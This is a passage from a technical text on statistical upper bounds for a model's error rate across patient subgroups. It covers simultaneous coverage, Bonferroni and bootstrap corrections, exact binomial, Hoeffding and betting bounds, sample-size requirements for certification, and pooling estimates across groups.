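Suppose the hospital publishes a 95% upper bound on the model's error rate for each of 20 patient groups. Readers could interpret the 95% in three ways. Pointwise coverage means that each bound, taken alone, holds with probability at least 95%. Simultaneous coverage means that all 20 bounds hold together with probability at least 95%. Readers may also assume that the 95% applies to whichever group the hospital singles out after seeing the results. Pointwise coverage does not guarantee either of the other two.

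If the groups share no patients and each bound has exactly 95% coverage, all 20 bounds hold with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. At 88% coverage, which the normal bound has with 100 examples and a 5% error rate, that probability falls to 8%. The guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove for known groups applies to each group separately, so thresholds with exactly 95% coverage for the seven subject categories of MATH-500 would all be safe only about 70% of the time.

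### A group picked for its low error rate

Suppose all 20 groups have 100 examples and the same true error rate of 5%, and the hospital highlights the group with the fewest errors. That group also has the lowest bound, so its bound fails whenever any of the 20 fails. With exactly 95% pointwise coverage, this happens 64% of the time. With the normal bound, it happens 92% of the time, because that bound falls below 5% for any group with two errors or fewer.

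The stated coverage of an upper bound averages over lucky and unlucky samples, but picking the group with the lowest observed error rate favors lucky ones, so the bound for that group can undercover. This effect is weaker when the groups' true risks differ a lot, because the group that looks best then more often has a low true risk.

Picking the group with the highest observed error rate has the opposite effect. That observed rate tends to overstate the group's true rate, so its upper bound falls below the true rate less often than the nominal failure rate. If all 20 groups have the same true error rate and the same size, the highest bound falls below that rate only when all 20 bounds do.

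### Dividing the failure probability

The Bonferroni correction gives each of k groups a failure probability of alpha / k. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most alpha, the sum of the individual chances, however much the groups overlap. With 20 groups and alpha = 5%, each bound may fail 0.25% of the time, and the normal multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.81. The count k has to include every group the evaluator examined, even those left out of the published results.

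The argument holds only if each bound meets its stricter level, and the normal bound is least accurate at strict levels. With an error rate of 5% and 100 examples, the one-term skewness formula gives a failure rate of 9.6% against a target of 5%, or 1.9 times the target. At the corrected target of 0.25%, it gives 1.1%, or 4.6 times the target. Relative to alpha, the skewness error grows roughly with the cube of z.

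Binomial sums show that the formula is too optimistic:

| Error rate 5%, 100 examples per group, 20 groups | Each bound at 95% | Each bound at 99.75% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal bound fails in one group | 11.8% | 3.7% |
| All 20 normal bounds hold | 8% | 47% |
| Exact binomial bound fails in one group | 3.7% | 0% |
| All 20 exact bounds hold | 47% | 100% |

The corrected normal bound still falls below 5% whenever a group has at most one error, so the list holds 47% of the time instead of the intended 95%. With the exact binomial bound, the list does hold at least 95% of the time, but the bound is looser. After five errors in 100, the correction raises the exact bound from 10.2% to 14.4%, while the corrected normal bound is 11.1%.

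A percentile bootstrap with 1,000 resamples has another problem at this level, because the corrected bound is the 99.75th percentile of the resample means and so depends on the two or three largest.

### Bootstrapping the largest deviation

Bonferroni is wasteful when groups overlap. Women, women over 60 and women over 60 with diabetes share many patients, so their bounds tend to fail together. The bootstrap can take account of this by treating all the groups in one resample:

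1. Resample the whole calibration set, group labels included.
2. For each group, compute how far the resample's mean loss falls below the observed mean, M_g − M*_g.
3. Record the largest of these drops across all groups.
4. Repeat many times, take the 95th percentile of the recorded values, and add it to every group's observed mean.

Because every group uses the same resample, the largest drop reflects the correlation between them. For 20 groups of equal size with normally distributed means, the one-sided 95% multiplier depends on the correlation as follows:

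| Correlation between any two groups' means | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.645 |

If two groups of equal size share half their examples, their error-rate estimates have a correlation of about 0.5. The critical value is therefore only slightly lower than Bonferroni's 2.81 unless the groups overlap heavily.

Unequal group sizes cause more trouble. At an error rate of 5%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 4.9 points in a group of 20 and 0.5 points in a group of 2,000. The largest drop nearly always comes from a small group, so the procedure gives the group of 2,000 a margin about ten times wider than necessary.

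Very small groups also break the calculation, because some resamples omit them. A group with no observed errors has no drop in any resample, so it adds nothing to the margin, even though it needs a wide one most.

### Auditing every subgroup

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, adapted the method to very large collections of groups. They bound the difference between a group's mean loss and a target, which equals the group risk when the target is zero. They mostly derive lower bounds, but show that upper bounds follow by symmetry.

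They note two faults in the plain bootstrap of the largest deviation. With many small groups, the observed means don't all converge as the dataset grows, so the bootstrap can't estimate the quantile. Even if it could, it would add the same margin to every group.

Their first repair multiplies each group's deviation by the square of the group's share of the data, which damps the small groups. (One factor is the true share and the other the observed share, and in each resample the bootstrap uses the observed and the resampled share.) If t is the 95th percentile of the largest damped deviation, the bound is

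UCB_g = M_g + t / share².

These bounds have the right simultaneous coverage in large samples, but they are vacuous for most groups because dividing by the square of a group's share widens the margin far too quickly as groups shrink.

The second repair also divides each damped deviation by a scale, s_g, before taking the maximum:

s_g = max(share, p*)^(3/2) × (standard deviation of the loss)

UCB_g = M_g + t × s_g / share²

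Here p* is a minimum share that the evaluator chooses, and the authors use 1%. For a group above p*, the powers of the share combine to 1 / sqrt(share), so the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as it does in the normal bound. Below p*, the scale stops shrinking, and the margin grows with 1 / share² again. Suppose both versions give a margin of 2 points to a group with half of the data:

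| Group's share | First version | Rescaled, p* = 1% | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 50 points | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 1% | 5,000 points | 14 points | 14 points |
| 0.5% | 20,000 points | 57 points | 20 points |
| 0.25% | 80,000 points | 226 points | 28 points |

As the dataset grows, the probability that every bound in the collection holds, including those for groups below p*, converges to exactly 1 − alpha. The bound for a group far below p* is of little use, however, because it can exceed 100%. The theorem requires a bounded loss and a collection of finite VC dimension, a measure of how many ways the groups can divide up a dataset. The collections of all intervals and all rectangles meet this condition even though they are infinite.

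The formula can use a separate standard deviation for each group, but Cherian and Candès found that estimating these can harm coverage in finite samples. They recommend using the standard deviation of the whole dataset instead. A group without errors then still gets a positive margin, whereas the normal bound gives it a margin of zero.

The guarantee still holds only for large samples. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 cases with an overall error rate of 5%, and uses the margins in the table, which give a group of 20 a margin of 14 points. If that group's true error rate is 20%, then in 6.9% of samples it has at most one error, and its bound is at most about 19%, below the true rate. This group alone therefore exceeds the 5% chance of a miss allowed for all the groups together.

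Their simulations show the same weakness. They computed nominal 90% simultaneous bounds in 200 trials at each sample size. In one experiment, the loss was a regression model's squared error and the groups were intervals of the input. In the other, the loss was how often prediction intervals missed the outcome.

| Calibration examples | Squared error, first version | Squared error, rescaled | Missed outcomes, rescaled |
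|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 84% | 81.5% |
| 200 | 83% | 81% | 87% |
| 400 | 86% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 800 | 89.5% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| 1,600 | 90.5% | 88% | 91% |

The Monte Carlo standard error is two to three points, so the figures for 800 and 1,600 examples are compatible with 90%, but several of the others aren't. Coverage of 81% means that some bound fails in 19% of trials instead of 10%, though Cherian and Candès call the gap at small sample sizes minimal. Some undercoverage is expected because squared errors are skewed to the right. The squared-error experiment was also a mild test of small groups, because its narrowest intervals held 10% of the data, well above the 1% floor.

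Rescaling made the bounds more useful. With 1,600 examples, the rescaled bounds confirmed a squared error below 0.5 in 74% of the intervals where this was true, compared with 38% for the first version.

The paper uses a weaker standard for flagging groups where a model does badly, because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The paper applies this method to COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, to find groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

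### The risk of the worst group

Sometimes the evaluator needs an upper bound only on the highest risk among the groups. The largest of the 20 individual bounds works for this without correction. Whichever group truly has the highest risk, its own bound holds with probability at least 95%. The largest bound is at least as high as that one, so it also holds at least 95% of the time.

A hospital that certifies the model only if all 20 bounds are within the tolerance wrongly certifies it at most 5% of the time. If it certifies the model separately for each group that passes, the chance of at least one wrong certification can reach 64%, so the hospital needs simultaneous bounds.

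Many evaluators would bootstrap the highest error rate directly, recording the maximum in each resample and reading off a percentile interval. This goes wrong when several groups are tied. Suppose k separate groups share the highest risk R and their means are approximately normal:

1. In any one group, the fraction of resamples whose mean is below R varies from sample to sample. It is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
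2. The maximum in a resample is below R only if every group's mean is, so the fraction of such resamples is the product of k of these numbers.
3. If the product is below 2.5%, the lower end of the 95% interval lies above R, and the whole interval misses.

This happens in 12% of samples with two tied groups, 69% with five and nearly all with 20. The resampled maximum is too high because resampling adds a second round of noise to an observed maximum that already overstates R. More data doesn't help if the groups are tied, and near ties behave much the same way until the sample is large enough to separate them.

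The mistake makes a percentile upper bound too high for the worst group's risk, which is safe but loose, and too low for the lowest risk among several groups. A nominal 95% percentile upper bound on the lowest risk falls below the true value 20% of the time with two tied groups and 82% of the time with five.

The evaluator may also not know which groups matter. *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, by Li, Namkoong and Xia, considers every subpopulation that is described by chosen attributes, such as age and race, and makes up at least a given share of the data. The worst case is the average expected error rate among the cases with the highest rates that make up that share. If 10% of patients have an expected error rate of 30% and the rest 2%, the worst 20% of patients have an average rate of 16%.

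Nobody can observe a patient's expected error rate, so Li and colleagues use half of the data to fit a model that predicts it and the other half to average the highest predictions. They then swap the halves and average the two estimates. They prove finite-sample limits on the estimation error, which are proportional to one over the share and contain an unspecified constant. These limits describe how quickly the estimate improves with more data, but they don't give the evaluator a bound to report.

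### Groups learned from the calibration data

Searching the calibration data for groups is also a form of selection. A program that looks for a region where the model does well will find one where the observed error rate happens to be below the true rate, so the region's bound will be too low, just as it is for the best-looking of 20 groups.

Splitting the calibration set solves this by using one part to define the groups and the other to compute the bounds. The second part is then a fresh sample for every group found in the first. Cherian and Candès suggest this for flagging, by fitting a regression tree on one part, treating each leaf as a group, and testing the groups on the other part.

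Splitting leaves fewer examples for computing the bound, but the result can still be as tight as Bonferroni's. Suppose the hospital reports on the best-looking of 20 groups, each with 100 examples, and that group has no errors. The exact upper bound with the Bonferroni correction is 5.8%. If the hospital instead picks the group using half of the examples, the ordinary exact bound on the group's other 50 examples is also 5.8%. Splitting gives the tighter bound when there are more than 20 groups, and Bonferroni does when there are fewer. A tree search examines far more than 20 regions, so splitting is usually better there.

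An evaluator can also declare a large collection of groups in advance and compute simultaneous bounds, which remain valid for any group in the collection that the evaluator picks after seeing the data. Cherian and Candès used 4,000 data points to bound the miss rate of prediction intervals in 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input. The intervals missed 10% of outcomes on average. With 95% confidence, no range of width 1 had a miss rate above 19.8%, and no range of width 2 had one above 17.0%.

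When no group labels exist, Huang and colleagues cluster the questions by uncertainty score, using three clusters in their experiments. They prove that each learned group keeps its coverage if separate parts of the calibration set are used for clustering and calibration. If the same data are used for both, a group's risk may exceed the tolerance by up to an unspecified constant times the share of questions that the clustering assigns differently from an ideal partition. They state this second guarantee for all groups at once, but their assumption is about one group at a time, which supports only about 86% joint confidence for three independent groups. Reusing the data probably does less damage here than in a search for low error rates, because the clustering uses the scores and not the losses.

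### Thresholds chosen after seeing the risk

Evaluators select among thresholds as well as groups. The usual rule, which takes the most permissive threshold that passes, is safe with pointwise bounds if the risk is monotone and the tolerance is fixed in advance. But people often look at the whole curve of risk against threshold, pick a compromise and report a bound at that point. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) measures how this affects coverage.

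Their model lists the objects in a photograph, and a higher threshold makes it list more. They chose the threshold that minimized the sum of the observed false negative and false positive rates, then applied a pointwise 90% upper bound to the false negative rate there. With either 300 or 500 calibration images, the bound fell below the true rate 14% of the time, instead of the allowed 10%. The excess is much smaller than for 20 independent groups because neighbouring thresholds share almost all their data.

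The remedy is a band that holds for the entire curve. For losses between 0 and 1 that only ever move in one direction as the threshold rises, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the band

observed risk + sqrt(ln(e / alpha) / (2n))

lies above the true risk at all thresholds at once with probability at least 1 − alpha, at any sample size. With 500 examples and alpha = 10%, the margin is 5.7 points, compared with 4.8 points for Hoeffding's inequality at one fixed threshold. Covering every threshold therefore adds little, but both margins are loose when the risk is low.

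For a narrower band, they bootstrap the largest deviation along the curve, as one does across groups. Thresholds are easier than groups because every threshold uses all n examples, so no point on the curve has a tiny sample. But the band has the same width everywhere, and the noisiest part of the curve, where the risk is moderate, tends to determine that width. An evaluator who would never accept a false negative rate of 40% still gets a wider band because of the noise there.

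Their restricted version leaves out those thresholds. With a cutoff of 10% on the observed risk and a total failure probability of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Bootstrap the largest deviation in either direction along the whole curve, using 1 percentage point of the failure probability.
2. Keep every threshold whose observed risk is below the cutoff plus twice that deviation. The extra allowance makes up for the fact that the observed risk, and so the set of thresholds below the cutoff, is itself random.
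3. Bootstrap the largest drop among the thresholds that remain, using the other 9 points, and add it to the observed risk.

In the photograph experiment, this band controlled the risk at the chosen threshold, and with 500 images it was on average only about one point higher than the pointwise bound. In the simulations, the resampled bands had close to the right coverage at moderate sample sizes. Their guarantee is again for large samples, so it doesn't apply to a group with 20 examples.

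### Why a valid procedure can look as if it fails

Reports often give the worst result across groups, and that figure falls short of the target even when the procedure is valid for every group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) shows this for prediction sets with a 90% target. It uses two image datasets with four groups each. In one, Waterbirds, each group is a combination of bird type and background type.

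With a single threshold for all images, one model's prediction sets contained the right label for 89% of all Waterbirds images but only 51% of waterbirds photographed on land. With a separate threshold for each group, the lowest coverage among the four groups was between 85.6% and 88.4% across eight combinations of dataset and model, still below 90%, although the average over the groups was 90.2%.

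The lowest of several noisy numbers tends to be below their average. For normally distributed estimates, the expected minimum lies 0.56 standard deviations below the mean with two groups and 1.03 with four. With 20 groups it lies 1.87 below. Octadion and colleagues simulated a procedure that was valid in every group, using their own group sizes:

| Dataset | Expected lowest coverage, valid procedure | Observed lowest coverage |
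|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.0% | 86.6% |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 88.5% | 88.0% |

Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the test data, but a threshold computed from only 66 calibration images can also be too low for every future image in that group, which a conformal guarantee allows.

Repeating the evaluation on different random splits helps distinguish a persistent failure from chance. With a single threshold, one group had the lowest coverage in 85% to 100% of evaluations of the ordinarily trained models. With separate thresholds, no group had the lowest coverage in more than 41% of evaluations, compared with the 25% expected if all four groups were equally likely to be lowest.

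Before running the experiments, Octadion and colleagues set a target of at least 88% for the lowest coverage under every training method. Separate thresholds met this target in one of the eight settings. On Waterbirds, the average result of a fully valid procedure would also have missed it.

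## Bounds with guaranteed coverage and the data they need

When a group has no observed errors, the normal and bootstrap upper bounds are 0, but a bound with guaranteed coverage must be greater than 0.

Suppose a method returns an upper bound u after n zero losses, and u is below 1 − alpha^(1/n). For any p between those two numbers, a group with error rate p produces n zeros with probability (1 − p)^n, which is more than alpha. In every such sample u is below p, so the method undercovers.

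Every valid upper bound for losses between 0 and 1 must therefore return at least

1 − alpha^(1/n)

when all n losses are zero. At the 95% level this floor is 13.9% for 20 examples, 5.8% for 50 and 3.0% for 100. The logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the floor is roughly ln(1/alpha) / n. Since ln(20) is 2.996, this gives the "rule of three": after n examples without an error, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

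The hospital with 20 cases of the rare condition can't certify an error rate below 13.9% by any valid method, even if the model gets every case right.

### How many examples certification takes

To certify a tolerance epsilon with no errors, the evaluator needs the floor to be at most epsilon, which means n ≥ ln(alpha) / ln(1 − epsilon). At 95% confidence this is 59 examples for a 5% tolerance and 299 for 1%. These are also the sizes at which the normal bound's coverage ceiling reached 95%, because both come from setting (1 − p)^n to 5%. Each error in the sample raises the requirement:

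| Errors in the sample | 10% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

If the hospital samples patients at random and 1% have the rare condition, it needs about 2,900 labelled cases to expect 29 from the group.

These are the smallest samples that can pass, and a good model will often fail at these sizes. A model with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting all 59 examples right. Adding examples can lower the chance of passing. With 92 examples, a 5% tolerance still allows no errors, so the chance falls to 40%. With 93, one error is allowed and the chance rises to 76%, and with 124 it is 87%. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, warn about this zigzag and recommend finding the sample size by searching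 upward from a small n.

A model needs more data to pass when its true error rate is closer to the tolerance. By their tables, a model with a 5% error rate needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of passing a 10% tolerance. For a 5% tolerance, the same chance takes 124 examples if the true rate is 1% and 234 if it is 2%. If the true rate is 4%, it takes about 2,700 by their normal approximation.

The sample size has to be fixed in advance. Suppose an evaluator tests 59 examples, sees an error, extends the sample to 93, and then to 124 if there is a second error. A model whose true error rate is just above 5% passes at one of the three sample sizes 9.3% of the time.

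### The exact binomial bound

For 0-1 losses, the exact binomial bound after k errors in n examples is the largest error rate that would produce k or fewer errors with probability at least alpha. Most software computes it as the (1 − alpha)-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. When k = 0, it equals the floor, the lowest bound any valid method can give for such a sample.

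Critics call the exact bound conservative. Liu and Kott find that with 30 examples it always covers true error rates below 9.5%. Any valid bound that never falls as errors accumulate does the same, because it must be at least 9.5% even when the 30 examples contain no errors. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra length of the exact interval and the extra sample size needed to offset it.

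### Three inequalities for graded losses

A graded loss doesn't follow a binomial distribution, so evaluators use inequalities that hold for any loss between 0 and 1. The simplest is Hoeffding's:

UCB_g = M + sqrt(ln(1/alpha) / (2n))

The margin depends only on n. It allows for the largest standard deviation such a loss can have, 0.5, so it is very loose when losses are usually near zero.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound takes the observed mean into account. Two inequalities limit the chance that a group with risk R produces a sample mean of M or less. The first, a sharper form of Hoeffding's, is exp(−n × h), where

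h = M × ln(M/R) + (1 − M) × ln((1 − M)/(1 − R)).

The second limit, by Bentkus, is e (about 2.72) times the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and rate R is at most nM rounded up to a whole number. The bound is the largest R for which both limits are at least alpha. If every loss is zero, the first limit is (1 − R)^n and the bound equals the floor.

Neither inequality uses the spread of the losses. The empirical Bernstein bound does:

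UCB_g = M + S × sqrt(2 ln(2/alpha) / n) + 7 ln(2/alpha) / (3(n − 1))

The middle term resembles the normal margin. The last term protects against a sample whose spread is too small, and in a small group it is larger than the other terms.

### Betting against a candidate risk

The fifth bound comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, and Bates and colleagues adapted it to a single side. It rests on the same kind of running score that Yu and colleagues used to choose thresholds. Imagine a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the group risk is below some candidate R:

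1. Before each example, the bettor chooses a stake v between 0 and 1, using only the losses seen so far.
2. After seeing the loss L, the bettor multiplies the wealth by 1 + v × (R − L). If R is 10% and v is 1, a correct answer multiplies wealth by 1.1 and an error multiplies it by 0.1. It takes about 24 correct answers to win back the cost of one error.
3. If the true risk is exactly R, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake. Like Yu and colleagues' score for an unsafe threshold, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.
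4. If the wealth does pass 20, the evaluator rules out R. With a stake of 1, this takes 32 correct answers in a row when R is 10%.
5. The evaluator plays the game for every candidate R. Wealth rises with R, so the bettor wins for all candidates above some value, and that value is the upper bound.

The bound is too low only if the bettor passed 20 in the game played at the true risk. Any staking rule that looks only at past losses keeps this guarantee, and a good rule makes the bound tighter. Bates and colleagues use

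v = min(1, sqrt(2 ln(1/alpha) / (n × V))),

where V is a running estimate of the variance that starts at 1/4. The bettor stakes more once the losses prove steady.

Over 50 correct answers, the stakes were 0.69, 0.88 and then 1 for the other 48, so the wealth for candidate R is (1 + 0.69R)(1 + 0.88R)(1 + R)^48. This wealth reaches 20 at R = 6.2%. A bettor who staked everything each time, with v = 1/(1 − R), would end with 1/(1 − R)^50 and reach 20 exactly at the floor of 5.8%, but one error would leave that bettor with nothing. The smaller stakes raise the bound by 0.4 points and leave some wealth after an error.

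*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the older Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of the betting method.

As in Yu and colleagues' method, the evaluator can check the bound after each example and stop as soon as it is below the tolerance. But the bound depends on the order of the examples, so the evaluator should fix a random order in advance. Otherwise, a vendor could reshuffle until the model passes. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also describe averaging the final wealth over many random orders, but for a related interval they found that this neither helped nor hurt.

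The method also extends to sampling without replacement, which suits an evaluator who only needs the error rate on a fixed list of cases. For 0-1 losses, this setting also has an exact calculation. If the hospital only needs the error rate for 100 archived patients, labels 50 of them at random and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound is four errors, or 4%, instead of 5.8%.

### The bounds on the same data

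The table gives 95% upper bounds for three samples. In the last one, every answer received a graded loss of 0.05.

| Method | 50 examples, no errors | 100 examples, 5 errors | 100 answers, each scored 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 5.8% | 10.2% | does not apply |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 5.8% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Betting | 6.2% | about 14% | 8.1% |
| Hoeffding | 17.3% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 17.6% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
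| Normal (no guarantee) | 0 | 8.6% | 5.0% |

The betting figure for five errors assumes that they are evenly spaced.

The last column shows why a bound for graded losses should use the spread of the losses. The floor argument also applies here. If 2.95% of answers scored 1 and the rest 0.05, the group risk would be 7.8%, and a sample of 100 would contain no bad answer 5% of the time. A valid bound therefore can't be below 7.8%, and the betting bound is only 0.3 points above that.

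The betting bound also works for the harm scores on which the skewness corrections failed. For the sample of 50 with no seriously harmful answer, the betting bound is about 7.1%, while the normal bound was half the true risk of 2.8%.

Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound for 0-1 losses and the betting bound for every other bounded loss. They found that for 0-1 losses, Hoeffding–Bentkus is more often tighter than the betting bound, especially when the mean is small. The exact bound is tighter than both for these losses, so the difference matters little in practice.

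Their suggested calibration set sizes fit graded losses that cluster around their mean, but are too small for 0-1 losses. They consider a set large enough when the bound is within 10% of the true risk, and from their simulations they suggest about 1,000 examples for a risk of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. For 0-1 losses at their 90% level, a margin of a tenth of the risk requires roughly 164 errors, which means about 1,500, 16,000 and 164,000 examples. With 10,000 examples and a risk of 0.1%, the sample would contain about ten errors, and the exact 90% bound after ten errors is 0.154%, which is 54% above the observed rate.

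### Wilson and Jeffreys

Some evaluators accept a bound whose coverage is close to nominal on average. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. The Jeffreys upper bound is the (1 − alpha)-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 0.5 and n − k + 0.5. It is a Bayesian bound, and its prior is equivalent to adding half an error and half a correct answer to the data.

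Their recommendation is for two-sided intervals, and good coverage is harder to achieve with an upper bound on a low error rate. After 50 examples without an error, the 95% upper bound is 5.1% by Wilson's formula and about 3.75% by Jeffreys'. Both are below the floor, so neither method can guarantee 95% coverage. Jeffreys' coverage falls to 85% when the true rate is just above 3.75%, and Wilson's falls to 93% when it is just above 5.1%. A larger sample moves these drops to lower error rates but doesn't remove them. Liu and Kott also found large downward spikes in one-sided Jeffreys coverage for rates near 0% and 100%, though the method did well between 20% and 80%.

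With five errors in 100, the Wilson upper bound is 9.9%, the Jeffreys bound 9.6% and the exact bound 10.2%, so an evaluator who needs a guarantee loses little by using the exact bound. For one-sided tests, Krishnamoorthy and Peng found that whenever the Wilson test stayed within its allowed type I error rate, it had the same type I error rate as the exact test. The two tests also needed the same sample size in every case they tabulated. The Wilson test was more likely than the exact test to pass a model only at sample sizes where it exceeded its allowed rate.

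### When the normal bound is good enough

The argument for using the normal bound on graded losses is that bounds with guaranteed coverage need more data to be as tight. In large samples, the betting margin approaches about 2.45 × sigma / sqrt(n) and the normal margin is 1.645 × sigma / sqrt(n), so the betting bound needs about 2.2 times as much data to match the normal margin. For 100 graded answers with a mean loss of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the normal bound is 33%, the betting bound about 35% and the Hoeffding bound 42%. The normal bound also has nearly the right coverage if the scores are spread evenly around their average.

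In small samples, the gap can determine whether an evaluator reports anything. Bates and colleagues used the normal bound to calibrate a protein-structure model on 35 proteins, because the exact inequalities were "hopelessly conservative" at that size. Over many random splits, the bound nearly controlled the risk, which they call encouraging. However, the true distances weren't available, so they sampled substitutes from the model's own predictions. This made the test mild, because the model's uncertainty was correct by construction.

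When the normal bound is reliable for 0-1 losses, it is barely tighter than the exact bound. With 200 errors in 4,000 examples, the normal bound is 5.57% and the exact bound is 5.60%.

### Choosing a bound

An evaluator can choose a bound using four checks, ideally before seeing the losses, because picking the lowest of several bounds afterwards invalidates their coverage guarantees.

1. **Count the errors.** The count that matters for certification is the number expected at the tolerance, which is n_g times epsilon and is known in advance. With 300 examples and a 5% tolerance it is 15. By the skewness formula, a nominal 95% normal bound would then fail about 8% of the time. With 0-1 losses the exact binomial bound makes the question unnecessary. With graded losses the evaluator should count only the large losses that make up most of the risk, and use the betting bound if fewer than about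 100 of them are expected.

2. **Check the range of the loss.** If the largest possible loss is B, divide every loss by B, compute the bound, and multiply it by B. B has to come from the definition of the loss. The largest loss in the sample won't do, because a larger one may simply not have occurred. With no known maximum, no method gives a finite guaranteed bound without some other outside limit.

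3. **Count the independent units.** For the 200 scans from 20 patients, the sample size is 20. When all 200 scans are correct, the valid bound is 13.9% instead of the 1.5% that an evaluator would get by counting scans.

4. **Simulate coverage at a plausible worst case.** Set the true risk at the tolerance, put as much of it as is believable into rare, large losses, and count how often the bound holds. For the harm scores with 200 answers, the normal bound would cover the risk about 88% of the time, so an evaluator who had planned to use it should switch.

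Bounding the error rates of several groups at once requires a smaller alpha for each group. With 20 groups and a Bonferroni correction, certifying that each error rate is at most 5% takes 117 error-free examples per group instead of 59.

### Borrowing data from other groups

When no group has enough data, an evaluator can use data from the other groups to help estimate each one. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) treats each group's observed error rate as a normal variable centred on its true rate, with variance sigma² / n_g and the same sigma for every group. It assumes that the true rate is a sum of random effects: one shared by everyone, one for each attribute such as sex or age, and one for the particular combination. Each group's estimate is a weighted average of its observed rate and the rate its attributes predict, with more weight on the prediction when the group is small.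 The method sets the size of each effect by minimizing an estimate of its own squared error, and it can use summary results from other organizations that tested the same model.

SureMap matched strong competitors on data from a single client and clearly outperformed them when several clients shared results. Khodak and colleagues judged it by the average distance between estimated and true error rates, not by coverage.

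A pooled bound can fail badly for an unusual group. Suppose the groups' true error rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and one group has 20 examples. A simple version of pooling gives that group's own data a weight of 14%. If the group has one error, the pooled 95% upper bound is about 8%, compared with an exact bound of 21.6%. For groups that follow the assumed distribution, the pooled bound holds about 95% of the time. But if this group's true rate is 15%, the pooled bound reaches 15% only when the model makes at least 11 errors in 20 cases. That almost never happens, so coverage for the group is close to zero. Finding such groups may be the reason for the audit.

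*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports the same tradeoff in simulated school assessments broken down by state and subgroup. A standard hierarchical model gave efficient but overconfident estimates. The paper's method, which adjusts how much it borrows, captured the true subgroup averages more often, but its intervals were wider and its estimates somewhat less accurate. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding which group to sample next, but a certificate should be based on the group's own data.

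### Controlling the risk on average

A weaker promise takes less data. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, choose a threshold for each group so that the expected loss on a new example from the group is at most epsilon. For a loss of at most 1, their rule takes the most permissive threshold at which

(sum of the group's losses + 1) / (n_g + 1) ≤ epsilon,

as if one more example had arrived with the worst possible loss. The loss must never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious.

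With a 5% tolerance, the rule needs at least 19 examples to return anything but the most cautious threshold, whereas a 95% upper confidence bound needs 59. Aldirawi and Guo prove that the same limit applies to other rules, with an argument much like the one for the floor. Suppose we shuffle n_g harmless cases with one harmful case, which causes a loss of 1 unless the threshold is at its most cautious. The harmful case is the new one with probability 1/(n_g + 1). If that probability exceeds epsilon, any fixed rule that relaxes the threshold after seeing only harmless cases has a risk above epsilon.

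Like the guarantee for conformal prediction sets, this one averages over calibration samples as well as future cases. With 19 calibration examples and a 0-1 loss that switches from 1 to 0 at a different threshold for each example, the chosen threshold has a true risk above 5% in 38% of calibration samples and above 10% in 14%. Choosing the threshold with a 95% upper confidence bound would keep the true risk from exceeding 5% in more than 5% of calibration samples.

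Software can also break the weaker guarantee in tiny groups. Zhong and colleagues found that when prediction sets were calibrated separately in each subgroup, their coverage followed k / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration patients in the subgroup and k is the rank of the score used as the cutoff. If the code uses the largest score when the group is too small, the expected coverage is n / (n + 1), or 83% with five patients, whatever the target coverage. Aldirawi and Guo's rule avoids this by using the most cautious threshold instead.

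For overlapping groups, such as women and people over 60, they calibrate each group separately and give each person the union of the resulting prediction sets. This keeps the guarantee for every group but can make the sets larger than necessary. Calibrating the combined sets directly sometimes makes them smaller, but neither approach was better in all their experiments.
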